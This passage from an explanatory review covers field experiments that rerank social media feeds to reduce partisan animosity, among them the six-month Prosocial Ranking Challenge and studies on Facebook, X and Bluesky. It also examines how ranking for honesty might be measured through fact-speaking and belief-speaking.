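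Uprank Bridging averages the scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second ranker calculates

score = B − ½P − ½T

where B is that average, P combines fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and T is the average of toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats. The researchers averaged scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation together before including them in P, because the three scores tended to rise and fall together.

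The two rankers can disagree about a post that is both thoughtful and angry. In this invented example, a nurse posts about a night on an understaffed ward and blames politicians for it, while a neighbour thanks the volunteers who cleaned up a park.

| Post | B | P | T | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neighbour | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

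The first ranker puts the nurse's post on top, and the second puts the neighbour's there. On average, each ranker moved a post by about 30% of the length of the batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

Challenging Stereotypes takes posts from several hundred news outlets, public figures and online communities. GPT-4o identifies posts that would surprise someone who holds the usual stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also rates the political leaning of each post and source, so the ranker can show people a post they probably disagree with from a source they usually agree with. Filters remove outrage bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts. The inserted posts alternate between liberal and conservative.

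Like Community Notes, Diverse Approval favours what both sides approve of, but it relies on a model's predictions instead of people's ratings. GPT-4o-mini predicts how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and Democrat would find a post. It gives the post a score from 1 to 5 for each party, and the post needs at least 3 for both. The team did not systematically check these scores against real people's opinions.

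Add News takes posts from 95 outlets that two rating organizations consider reliable, drawing half from moderate sources and a quarter each from the left and right. A language model then finds the news posts closest in topic to what the user has been seeing. Neither step assesses the values in a post. The topic matching also doesn't account for political balance, so one user's news could lean further to one side than the overall mix.

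### How long the new feeds lasted

As in the ten-day experiment, a browser extension altered the feeds, and the control group's posts took equally long to load. Everyone saw their ordinary feeds for at least two weeks after joining, so the researchers could compare how much each group changed from its starting point.

The experiment ran for six months, but by the final survey the two Jigsaw rankers had run for only a little over four months and the three competition winners for about three. The Jigsaw rankers started on September 6. The competition winners started about a month later on X and Reddit, and on October 21 on Facebook. Participants answered a second survey in the week before the November 5 election and the final one between January 10 and 20.

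The published estimates combine both follow-up surveys, and more people answered the November survey before the election (5,700) than the final one in January (3,739). For the competition winners, many answers came after only four weeks of altered feeds on X and Reddit and one or two weeks on Facebook. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the effect after users had adjusted to the new feeds, which they say takes about three months. That is plausible for the January answers but not for the November ones.

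Technical failures also weakened two of the rankers around the time of the surveys. The program that collected news for Facebook stopped working around the week of the pre-election survey. The system that rated new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed around January 12, in the middle of the final survey, and the ranker served older posts until the end of the month.

### What happened to polarization

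The main measure is an index that combines how much higher people rate their own party's supporters than the other party's on a thermometer scale with how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party than from the other. Across all five rankers, this index fell by 0.027 SD relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051.

An effect of this size is hard to see in individuals. In a random pair of one person with an altered feed and one from the control group, the person with the altered feed would be less polarized about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect.

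| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Social trust (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.097* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.041 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.078 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.068 |
| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.062* |

An asterisk marks an effect significant at the 5% level. Only two rankers significantly reduced polarization on their own, but Ranking Challenge, the project's newsletter, acknowledges that the experiment was too small to detect differences between the rankers. The experiment therefore can't show that adding news works better than seeking diverse approval, or that upranking constructive posts works only if the ranker also downranks hostile ones. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry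 in a library of design ideas for platforms, lists upranking alone as a way to reduce partisan animosity and rates the evidence "Emergent". Even that rating is generous, since the ranker that only upranked had no detectable effect.

The thermometer gap shrank by 1.48 degrees, from an average of about 40. This estimate is less certain than the one for the index, and its confidence interval runs from a 3-degree fall to a slight rise. Polarization fell by similar amounts among Republicans (0.032 SD) and Democrats (0.026 SD).

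About half of the fall in the index came from cooler feelings toward people's own party. Neither the warming toward the other party nor the cooling toward their own was statistically significant by itself. Someone who rates their own party 70 instead of 72 counts as less polarized even if they dislike the other party as much as before. The rankers may have made people less tribal or a little more disappointed in their own party, and either change would lower the index.

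The rise in social trust is some evidence for the more favourable interpretation. People with altered feeds moved 1.7 points on a 100-point scale toward the view that most people can be trusted. The question does not mention parties, so disappointment with one's own side would not explain the change. But trust was a secondary outcome, and the statistical evidence is only moderately strong (p ≈ 0.03).

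### What did not change

The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, well-being, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for violence. Some of these estimates are more precise than others. The interval for well-being runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, which rules out all but very small effects. The interval for news knowledge, from −0.11 to +0.07 SD, is wide enough to include a change several times the size of the effect on polarization.

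Each survey asked participants to tell true headlines from altered ones. Add News was designed partly to inform people, but participants who received its extra news did no better on this test. Across all five rankers, Republicans with altered feeds did 0.147 SD worse than Republicans in the control group, while Democrats did slightly better. This could be chance, because the researchers made dozens of such subgroup comparisons.

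### Time on the platforms and user experience

The effect on time spent differed between platforms. The table shows the change in minutes per day, again with an asterisk for effects significant at the 5% level. For comparison, participants spent an average of about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and just under 2 on Reddit, counting only use in the browser with the extension.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
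|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

For all five rankers together, Stray and colleagues report that users spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X, or changes of 12 to 22 seconds. But these figures are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate effects would be 0.29 less, 0.12 less and 0.13 more. The difference may arise because the competition winners started late. The statistical model compares people only with others who joined at the same time and were equally far into the experiment on the same date, so users of the later rankers would have had few matches in the control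 group. Whatever the reason, the combined figures are best treated as estimates for the Jigsaw rankers.

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. This holds for X, where the two rankers that clearly reduced polarization either increased the time people spent there or left it statistically unchanged. On Facebook, each of these rankers reduced people's time in the browser by about 7%. The team does not know why the platforms differ. The increase on X contrasts with the ten-day experiment, in which people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on the platform.

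Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval both replace political posts with ones from a prepared set. Across the three platforms, Challenging Stereotypes increased how often people liked, shared or otherwise reacted to posts by about 11%, while Diverse Approval reduced it by about 9%. Posts that surprise people may provoke more reactions than posts a model expects both parties to appreciate.

To measure user experience, the researchers asked people whether, on each platform, they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The resulting index fell by 0.038 SD, a larger change than the one in polarization and one with stronger statistical evidence. Most of the drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which show people posts from accounts they don't follow. Ranking Challenge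 suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, and says that the team never tested the rankers on users to improve them before the experiment.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was the only ranker that significantly reduced polarization without a detectable loss in user experience. Of the five rankers, it is also the most similar to the method used in the ten-day experiment.

### Ten outcomes and no correction

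Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered ten primary outcomes in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* before the experiment began. Affective polarization was fourth on the list, and the registration included no plan to correct for the number of tests. The published paper does not describe a correction either.

The simplest correction for testing several outcomes divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.5% here. The fall in user experience, with a p-value of about 0.002, would still be significant, but the pooled effect on polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not. The change in total time across the three platforms, which was the registered measure of time, was not significant even without a correction.

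This correction is strict, and arguably should not be applied to polarization. Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce it, earlier experiments had also suggested a reduction, and the researchers had planned to combine all five. All five estimates show a reduction, but they are not independent, because the rankers share one control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarized than it otherwise would have, all five rankers would look effective. Together with the ten-day experiment, the result makes a small real effect likely, but it would be weak evidence alone.

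When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer statistically significant, though the sample was also much smaller. When they excluded only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at 0.027 SD. It is therefore unclear whether changing Facebook and Reddit feeds alone would reduce polarization.

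### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

The project cost almost a million dollars, much of it spent on finding participants. The team paid more than a dozen market research companies to ask people whether they used social media on a desktop computer and would install an extension.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
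| Kept it for a week and completed the first survey | 9,386 |
| Answered the pre-election survey | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey | 3,739 |

Only 22% of those who installed the extension answered the final survey, though the researchers had hoped to keep up to 80% of their participants. They later suggested that many people misunderstood when they would be paid and removed the extension immediately.

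These early losses don't bias the comparison, because nobody's feed had changed yet. Later losses could, for example if people who disliked political news dropped out of the Add News group but similar people stayed in the control group. Stray and colleagues found that about 53% of people answered at least one of the two later surveys, both among those with altered feeds and in the control group. This is reassuring, though it doesn't show that the groups were equally likely to answer the final survey.

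The loss of participants makes it harder to apply the result to other people. Those who remained were willing to let researchers collect their feeds for months in return for about $10, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. They also had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer.

The extension could not change what participants saw on their phones. About half of the participants reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but they averaged only about ten minutes in the altered feeds. Stray and colleagues argue that the effect would be larger if the ranking also applied to phones. That is reasonable, but the effect may not grow in proportion to exposure, and the experiment did not test different amounts of exposure.

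### Jigsaw's role and the end of Perspective

Google Jigsaw paid for part of the two arms that used its classifiers. Three of the paper's authors helped implement these rankers, at least two of them at Jigsaw, and the paper declares no competing interests. Jigsaw had an interest in the result because it was helping to test its own product. Several features of the study limit the risk of bias. Jigsaw was one of eight listed funders, the researchers registered the outcomes in advance, and they published the weak result for Uprank Bridging as well as the better result for the other Jigsaw ranker. People outside the company also led the data analysis.

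Repeating the experiment will soon require a replacement for Perspective. As of December 2026, Perspective still works for existing users, but Jigsaw's *Perspective API* states that the service will end on December 31. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests in February and will not help users migrate. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate service. Many researchers will lose a tool they relied on. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers that had used or examined Perspective, including 50 that measured toxicity in online discussions.

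Stray and colleagues published the definitions and weights for the Jigsaw rankers, so someone could repeat the experiment by giving the same definitions to a newer language model. A successful repetition would support the general idea, but the new classifier could be the reason if it failed.

Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software for ranking feeds on Bluesky and related apps. Bluesky users can already choose a feed called MySky, which considers whether posts are constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the feed had more than 60,000 users by the end of August.

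### Comparing the effect with the ten-day experiment

Stray and colleagues found a 1.5-degree change in the gap between the parties. They describe this as similar to the 2.1-degree change in the ten-day experiment, but that figure measures warmth toward the other party alone.

A person who rates their own party 75 degrees and the other party 35 has a gap of 40 degrees. The ten-day experiment would raise their rating of the other party to about 37.1, shrinking the gap to 37.9 if their rating of their own party stayed the same. The six-month experiment would shrink the gap to about 38.5, but only part of that change would be warmth toward the other party. If the change in thermometer ratings split between the two parties as evenly as the change in the index did, the person would rate the other party 35.7 and their own 74.2. On this rough calculation, the six-month experiment raised warmth toward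 the other party by about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in the ten-day experiment.

One would expect a smaller effect in the six-month experiment, which included people who hardly used some of the platforms. The ten-day experiment admitted only people with enough politics in their feeds, removed nearly all hostile posts from view and paid participants to visit X every day. The intervals around both estimates are also wide enough that the true effects could be closer together or further apart than the estimates are.

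### Converting the effect into years

The researchers also express their result in years. The gap between the parties has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so they divide 1.5 by 0.6 and conclude that the rankers reversed about two and a half years of rising polarization. Both figures describe the same kind of quantity, because the long-term trend that Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* is also a trend in the gap.

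The answer depends heavily on the chosen rate. The gap grew from 27 degrees in 1978 to about 46 in 2016, or 0.5 a year, and at that rate the same result would equal three years of change. More recently, animosity toward the other party rose by 7% of the scale between the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). That is about 1.8 degrees a year. At this rate, the 2.1 degrees in the ten-day experiment equal little more than one year of change instead of three, and the estimated 0.7 degrees in the six-month experiment equal about five months.

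Expressing the effect in years also hides its uncertainty. At 0.6 degrees a year, the confidence interval for the thermometer gap runs from about five years of reversal to none. "Two and a half years" can also make the effect sound larger than it is. The rankers removed less than 4% of the existing gap.

The Preamble's *We Don't Disagree, We Just Dislike Each Other* shows that partisans' feelings toward the rival party have fallen sharply since 1980. The rankers did not reverse that decline. A feed that makes people cooler toward their own party narrows the gap between their feelings toward the two parties without restoring the lost warmth toward the rival party.

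### One-off treatments and lasting change

Researchers have tried many other ways to reduce partisan animosity, such as correcting people's mistaken beliefs about the other party or getting them to talk to an opponent. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 such treatments from 25 studies. On average, the treatments improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. But three quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week, and almost none of it remained after two weeks.

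| Study | Measure | Effect in degrees | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock platform, downranking | Warmth toward the other party | 5.0 | Minutes after reading |
| Ten-day experiment, fewer hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | 2.1 | One day after the last altered feed |
| Six-month experiment, all rankers | Gap between the parties | 1.5 | While the altered feeds were running |
| Holliday and colleagues' review | Warmth toward the other party | 5.4 | Initial effect, nearly gone after two weeks |

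A typical one-off treatment therefore has a much larger initial effect than a changed feed. About 1.4 points of that effect would remain after a week, still more than the estimated 0.7 degrees of warmth in the six-month experiment. But a platform can keep a changed feed running for everyone, whereas few people will do a civility exercise every fortnight.

Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment supports only the claim that an effect can exist while the altered feed is running. The researchers did not survey people after removing the extension, so the effect may fade as quickly as those in the review. They also did not publish separate estimates for November and January, which could have hinted at whether the effect was growing.

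Holliday and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that more exposure would keep adding to the effect. In experiments with about 3,500 and 5,000 participants, they gave one group several treatments at once and another group a repeated "booster" treatment. Neither approach produced a substantially larger or more durable effect. This result may not carry over to a feed, which delivers many small doses in a different form.

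Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change will probably require political leaders to behave differently and have different incentives. Stray and colleagues reply that ranking is one of those incentives, because politicians and journalists adapt to whatever a platform rewards. Their experiment could not test this, because people writing posts had no reason to change them for a few thousand readers with a browser extension.

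## Field experiments that change the feed without judging each post's values

A platform can change its feed without scoring posts for values by sorting them by date, leaving out reshared posts, or showing less from sources that share the user's politics. None of these changes requires a language model or a decision about which values to promote. If they reduce partisan animosity as much as value-based reranking does, the scoring adds little. On the mock platform PolitiFeed, sorting by date worked as well as downranking hostile posts, but on real platforms researchers have mostly found that sorting by date leaves animosity unchanged.

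### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics ran three such experiments with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved people from ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological ones. According to a summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them less active, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

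In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues tested a Facebook feed without reshared posts. They detected no change in users' beliefs or political opinions.

Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the amount of content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third from September 24 to December 23. They surveyed users after the election, while the change was still in place, and found no measurable effect on affective polarization. The other two experiments had samples of similar size.

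With so many people and three months of altered feeds, the researchers would probably have detected a large effect. But the participants had already used Meta's ranked feeds for years. If ranking had influenced their opinions or which accounts they followed, three months without it might not have reversed that influence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested this possibility on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the other 3,759.

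The table shows the effects in SD, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in some of their views. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching to the chronological feed did not make people less conservative.

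Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. Someone who follows an activist still sees their posts after switching back to a chronological feed. But the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, since users had to choose the chronological feed.

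Researchers who only switch an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect it had earlier. This may be why the Meta experiments found no change in political attitudes. It does not explain their results for affective polarization, because switching X's algorithm on did not change that either.

The estimates for polarization are fairly precise. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests the true effects are within about 0.04 standard deviations of zero. However, the measure combines feelings about the parties with party allegiance, which people seldom change in seven weeks, so the effect on feelings alone could be somewhat larger.

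### Three feeds on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built their own feeds on Bluesky. They recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

One feed showed the newest posts first. Another, the engagement feed, favoured posts that were popular on Bluesky and similar to those the person had reacted to before. The last feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", started from the engagement ranking. It moved political posts down if Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, scored them as toxic or if their author had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and moved them up if Perspective scored them as constructive.

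In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. But the published formula scores posts for toxicity and constructiveness, which contradicts his description. The diversified feed is therefore partly value-based reranking, and only the chronological feed shows what happens without such scores.

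The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight reports that the engagement feed had 57.3% more political posts than the chronological feed after the election, so the higher figure probably refers to outrage.

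The diversified feed had less toxic, political and negative content than the engagement feed. In the journal's published reviews of *Redesigning algorithms*, a referee objected that this result is almost mechanical, because the researchers had designed the feed to reduce toxicity. The chronological feed is more informative because it sorts posts only by date. Its content closely matched that of Bluesky as a whole, while the diversified feed still had more posts about social groups, morality and emotions than the platform average. Sorting by date therefore reduced such content more than adding penalties to an engagement ranking did.

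The diversified feed also contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although its formula favoured them. Brady and colleagues found that about 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking promotes. People who posted very often wrote more constructive posts on average, so penalizing frequent posters removed some constructive posts. Combining several scores can therefore produce the opposite of what one of them is meant to achieve.

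### Perceived norms, animosity and enjoyment

Before the election, people with the engagement feed estimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky 3.75 percentage points lower than people with the chronological feed did. Both groups greatly overestimated the share, the chronological group by about 33 points. Brady and colleagues had instead expected people who saw more hostile posts to think such posts were more common and more acceptable.

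People with the engagement feed also thought that others found toxic political posts less acceptable, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Brady suggests that these people saw other users objecting to toxic posts and took this as disapproval. As expected, however, people with the engagement feed thought that members of their network disliked the other party more, especially after the election.

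The evidence about people's own animosity is weaker. Brady and colleagues had planned to make it a main outcome, but referees warned that about 530 people per feed were too few. One noted that the study could detect effects no smaller than 0.10 SD, while Ro'ee Levy's earlier Facebook experiment had found an effect of 0.03 to 0.06 SD, one of the larger effects in the field. The team made perceived animosity a main outcome instead and measured people's own animosity only as an exploratory outcome.

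The chronological feed reduced users' own animosity, an exception to the null results on Facebook, Instagram and X. But the study had so few people per feed that it may well overestimate the effect.

After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. All three groups logged in about equally often. The researchers found no clear effect on how people posted or reacted, but reactions to hostile posts were so rare that the study could rule out only very large changes in them, such as a tripling.

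The analysis included only 1,475 people, even after the team lowered the participation requirement from 75% of the study to 63% with the editors' approval. Dropout was highest in the chronological group, at 21.8%, and lowest in the diversified group, at 17.2%. This difference could be due to chance, and the team reports similar results with fewer people excluded. The team also replaced missing answers with the average for the person's group, which can make estimates look more precise than they are.

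The researchers did not correct their main analyses for the number of tests, arguing that they had predicted the direction of each effect. A referee replied that predicting a direction does not solve the problem of multiple testing. They agreed and corrected the exploratory results, but left the main ones uncorrected.

### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues argue that changing a feed's order or its political balance is too diffuse to have much effect on polarization, whereas scoring posts lets researchers target the content that causes it. The data from X support the first part of this argument. In the chronological feed, news organizations supplied 27% of posts instead of 11%, and entertainment accounts supplied 42% instead of 52%, but the share of political posts fell only from 50% to 47%. In the ten-day experiment, downranking kept about nine in ten hostile political posts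 out of view and left most of the feed alone.

Yet some changes that ignore values have also reduced polarization. In the six-month experiment, adding reliable news worked about as well as the best value-based ranker. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* also describes a study in which Levy recruited Facebook users through a survey and encouraged them to follow political news accounts. This method did not score posts, but its effect was at least as large as the average effect in the six-month experiment.

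Platform alone cannot explain the contrast, because Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization on X, where the ten-day experiment took place a year later. The timing may have mattered, because the later experiment ran in the turbulent summer of 2024, when hostile posts may have been more common or more upsetting.

Another possibility is that the value-based experiments removed more hostility. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources by a third, but many posts from those sources are harmless, and hostile posts can come from elsewhere. On Bluesky, participants whose diversified feeds removed a lot of group-related, moral or emotional content differed by only about 2.5 percentage points from those whose feeds removed a little. The size of the change is hard to separate from its precision, because a precise method can remove many more hostile posts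 without emptying the feed.

Chance may also account for part of the contrast. A significant result in one study and a nonsignificant one in another do not prove that the effects differ. The six-month experiment reduced polarization by 0.027 SD, which is within the range of effects consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' results for a chronological feed. The studies used different indexes, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no clear evidence that scoring posts worked better. The two-degree effect in the ten-day experiment is harder to reconcile with the null results, though its confidence interval almost reaches zero.

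Precise targeting seems the most plausible explanation for the larger effect in the ten-day experiment. But no field experiment has directly compared downranking hostile posts in a platform's own feed with sorting that feed by date.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the feeds side by side on one platform by randomly assigning people to four groups. The first would keep the engagement feed, the second would get a chronological feed, and the third would have hostile political posts moved down. The fourth would have an equal number of civil political posts moved down, to show whether seeing less politics is enough to produce the same effects. Moving down half of the hostile posts for some people and nearly all of them for others would test whether larger changes have larger effects.

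Such an experiment would need many participants. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, researchers need about

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. For an effect of 0.03 SD, this is almost 18,000 per group. If people's answers before the experiment accounted for three quarters of the differences in their later answers, about 4,400 per group would be enough, or nearly 18,000 in total. Brady and colleagues had fewer than 500 per group.

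Open platforms remove some of the other obstacles. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders can change working parts of these platforms, such as the ranking, the moderation or the app, without partnering with the company. On Bluesky, researchers can collect public posts as they appear and offer their own feed, which people can use on their phones. Brady's team collected about 20 million posts this way. A browser extension can usually rerank only the few dozen posts that a platform has just sent.

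Researchers on an open platform can measure behaviour as well as survey answers. One referee of *Redesigning algorithms* suggested sending participants friend requests from accounts that support different parties, to test whether people with less hostile feeds are more willing to connect with political opponents.

It would still be difficult to recruit enough people, especially Republicans, because Bluesky's users lean left. Brady's team had to screen out many illegitimate sign-ups. An open platform can also change quickly during an experiment. Daily posts, likes and new follows on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and people who joined from September onward expressed more moral outrage than earlier users.

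## Evidence on ranking for honesty and accuracy

Most experiments with reranked feeds have measured how people feel about political opponents, but users of Alexandria, the browser extension with 78 values, also asked on average for more honest and accurate posts. These requests are ambiguous because an "honest" post can praise honesty, be sincere, or be true.

### Three meanings of an honest post

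The table applies the three meanings to invented posts that a town's residents might write.

| Post | Does it praise honesty? | Does the author mean it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always tell your children the truth. Honesty is everything." | Yes | Probably | It is advice, so there is little to check |
| "I honestly feel our tap water is making us sick." | No | It sounds heartfelt | Only health and water data could show this |
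| "Our tap water passed every safety test last year." | No | The text gives no clue | The test results would settle it |

A classifier that reads only the text can easily recognize that the advice about children praises honesty. It can also estimate sincerity from style, and would probably choose the post that starts with "I honestly feel", but someone selling water filters could write the same sentence without believing it. The text can't show whether the water passed all its safety tests, because a post saying it did would read the same if the water had failed two of them. A system that ranks for truth therefore needs the test results.

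Alexandria's definition of "Honest" is "Being sincere and truthful", which combines two of these meanings. But Kolluri and colleagues ask the model only how strongly a post "reflects" the concept and give it no outside evidence, so a post about the importance of honesty could score higher than a true report that never mentions it. The library's definition of accuracy, "Ensuring the correctness and reliability of information", has the same weakness. Neither value was among the 12 the team compared with human ratings. Even close agreement would have shown only that the model's scores matched people's impressions of the text.

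### Fact-speaking and belief-speaking

Voters also disagree about what honesty is. Polls found that about three quarters of Republicans considered Donald Trump honest at various points in his first presidency, while *The Washington Post* counted more than 30,000 false or misleading statements by him. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023), in *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, argue that this makes sense if people consider politicians honest when they speak their minds. They distinguish this belief-speaking, which expresses what the speaker thinks and feels without regard to factual accuracy, from fact-speaking, which means looking for accurate information and updating one's beliefs to fit it.

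To measure fact-speaking and belief-speaking, the researchers compiled a list of 37 words for each and checked the lists with human raters. The fact-speaking list includes "evidence", "proof" and "examine", and the belief-speaking list includes "feel", "opinion" and "common sense". The researchers then used GloVe, an older language-processing method that represents each word as a series of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the numbers for each list and for each of 4.5 million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022, then calculated how similar each tweet was to each list.

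*Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies* (Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2025) combines fact-speaking and belief-speaking into one score by putting both on the same scale and subtracting belief-speaking from fact-speaking. A tweet 0.5 SD above average on fact-speaking and 1.2 SD above average on belief-speaking scores −0.7, so it counts as belief-speaking.

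The scores agree fairly well with people's judgments. The belief-speaking score ranks a tweet that most raters considered belief-speaking above one that they did not 82% of the time. The figure for fact-speaking is 77%. Both figures may be lower for ordinary tweets, because Lasser and colleagues tested tweets with clearly high or low scores. Among *New York Times* articles, science scored highest on fact-speaking and opinion scored highest on belief-speaking, as the researchers had expected, but political articles scored lowest on both.

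Neither score measures truth, so the false claim "The evidence proves that NASA faked the moon landing" would probably count as fact-speaking. Carrella and colleagues point out that politicians can use fact-speaking to disguise falsehoods and can express accurate information as belief.

Lasser and colleagues used NewsGuard, which rates news sites from 0 to 100 for trustworthiness, to score the websites that politicians linked to in tweets. In both parties, tweets with more fact-speaking linked to more trustworthy sites. Tweets with more belief-speaking linked to less trustworthy sites among Republicans, but the association was not significant among Democrats. The researchers report that a 10% increase in belief-speaking predicted a 12.8-point drop in the ratings of sites Republicans linked to. However, their published coefficient seems to give that drop for an increase of a full unit of similarity,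 in which case an increase of 0.1 would predict a drop of only about 1.3 points.

Belief-speaking would therefore be a poor signal for downranking. The two parties used it about equally in the most recent years studied, so a penalty would affect both, but belief-speaking would indicate source quality only for Republicans. The penalty would also push down much ordinary political speech, since typical words in belief-speaking tweets include "freedom" and "liberty" for Republicans and "justice" and "discrimination" for Democrats.

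### How replies take up the style of a post

Carrella and colleagues tested whether people reply to politicians in the style of the politician's tweet. The 97,510 replies to 10,164 tweets tended to match the tweet's style, whether fact-speaking or belief-speaking. People who favour one style might follow politicians who use it, so the researchers also looked at people who had replied to both kinds of tweet from the same politician. These people shifted their style toward that of the tweet by 0.27 SD.

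In a preregistered experiment, 394 Americans replied to ten political tweets that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written in fact-speaking and belief-speaking versions. Each person saw a randomly chosen version. The replies again matched the tweets, this time by 0.73 SD, so the style of a post affects the style of the replies. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary tweets, because the researchers had chosen the versions with the most extreme scores. Some of the effect may also come from people repeating words in the tweet. For example, someone who answers "the evidence shows" with "what evidence?" uses a fact-speaking word without offering any facts.

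On Twitter, fact-speaking tweets also got slightly less hostile replies. The experiment did not confirm this, and its estimate was in the opposite direction (p = 0.053). Neither research team changed anyone's feed. A feed with more fact-speaking posts might lead people to mention evidence more often, but there is little reason to expect more accurate or friendlier replies.

### How ranking by votes affects beliefs

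To find out whether ranking makes people's beliefs more accurate, researchers have to measure them before and after people read a feed. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) did this with a miniature social network. The 2026 version, published at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, reports the same main findings.

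In the first stage, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. They could upvote or downvote each post, or pass if they were unsure or indifferent. They upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their existing beliefs and 24% of those that disagreed.

In the second stage, 995 other people rated their beliefs on the six topics from 0 to 100. For each topic, they read three posts and then rated their belief again. Half were liberals and half conservatives, and each person was randomly assigned one of five feeds.

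| Feed | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three posts |
| Engagement | Posts with the most votes, up or down |
| Personalized engagement | Posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own side |
| Bridging | Posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Posts with the most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side |

All of these feeds except the random one used only the votes from the first stage, and no language model scored or ranked the posts. The experiment therefore tests criteria a feed could use to promote posts, but not whether a model could identify posts that meet them from their text.

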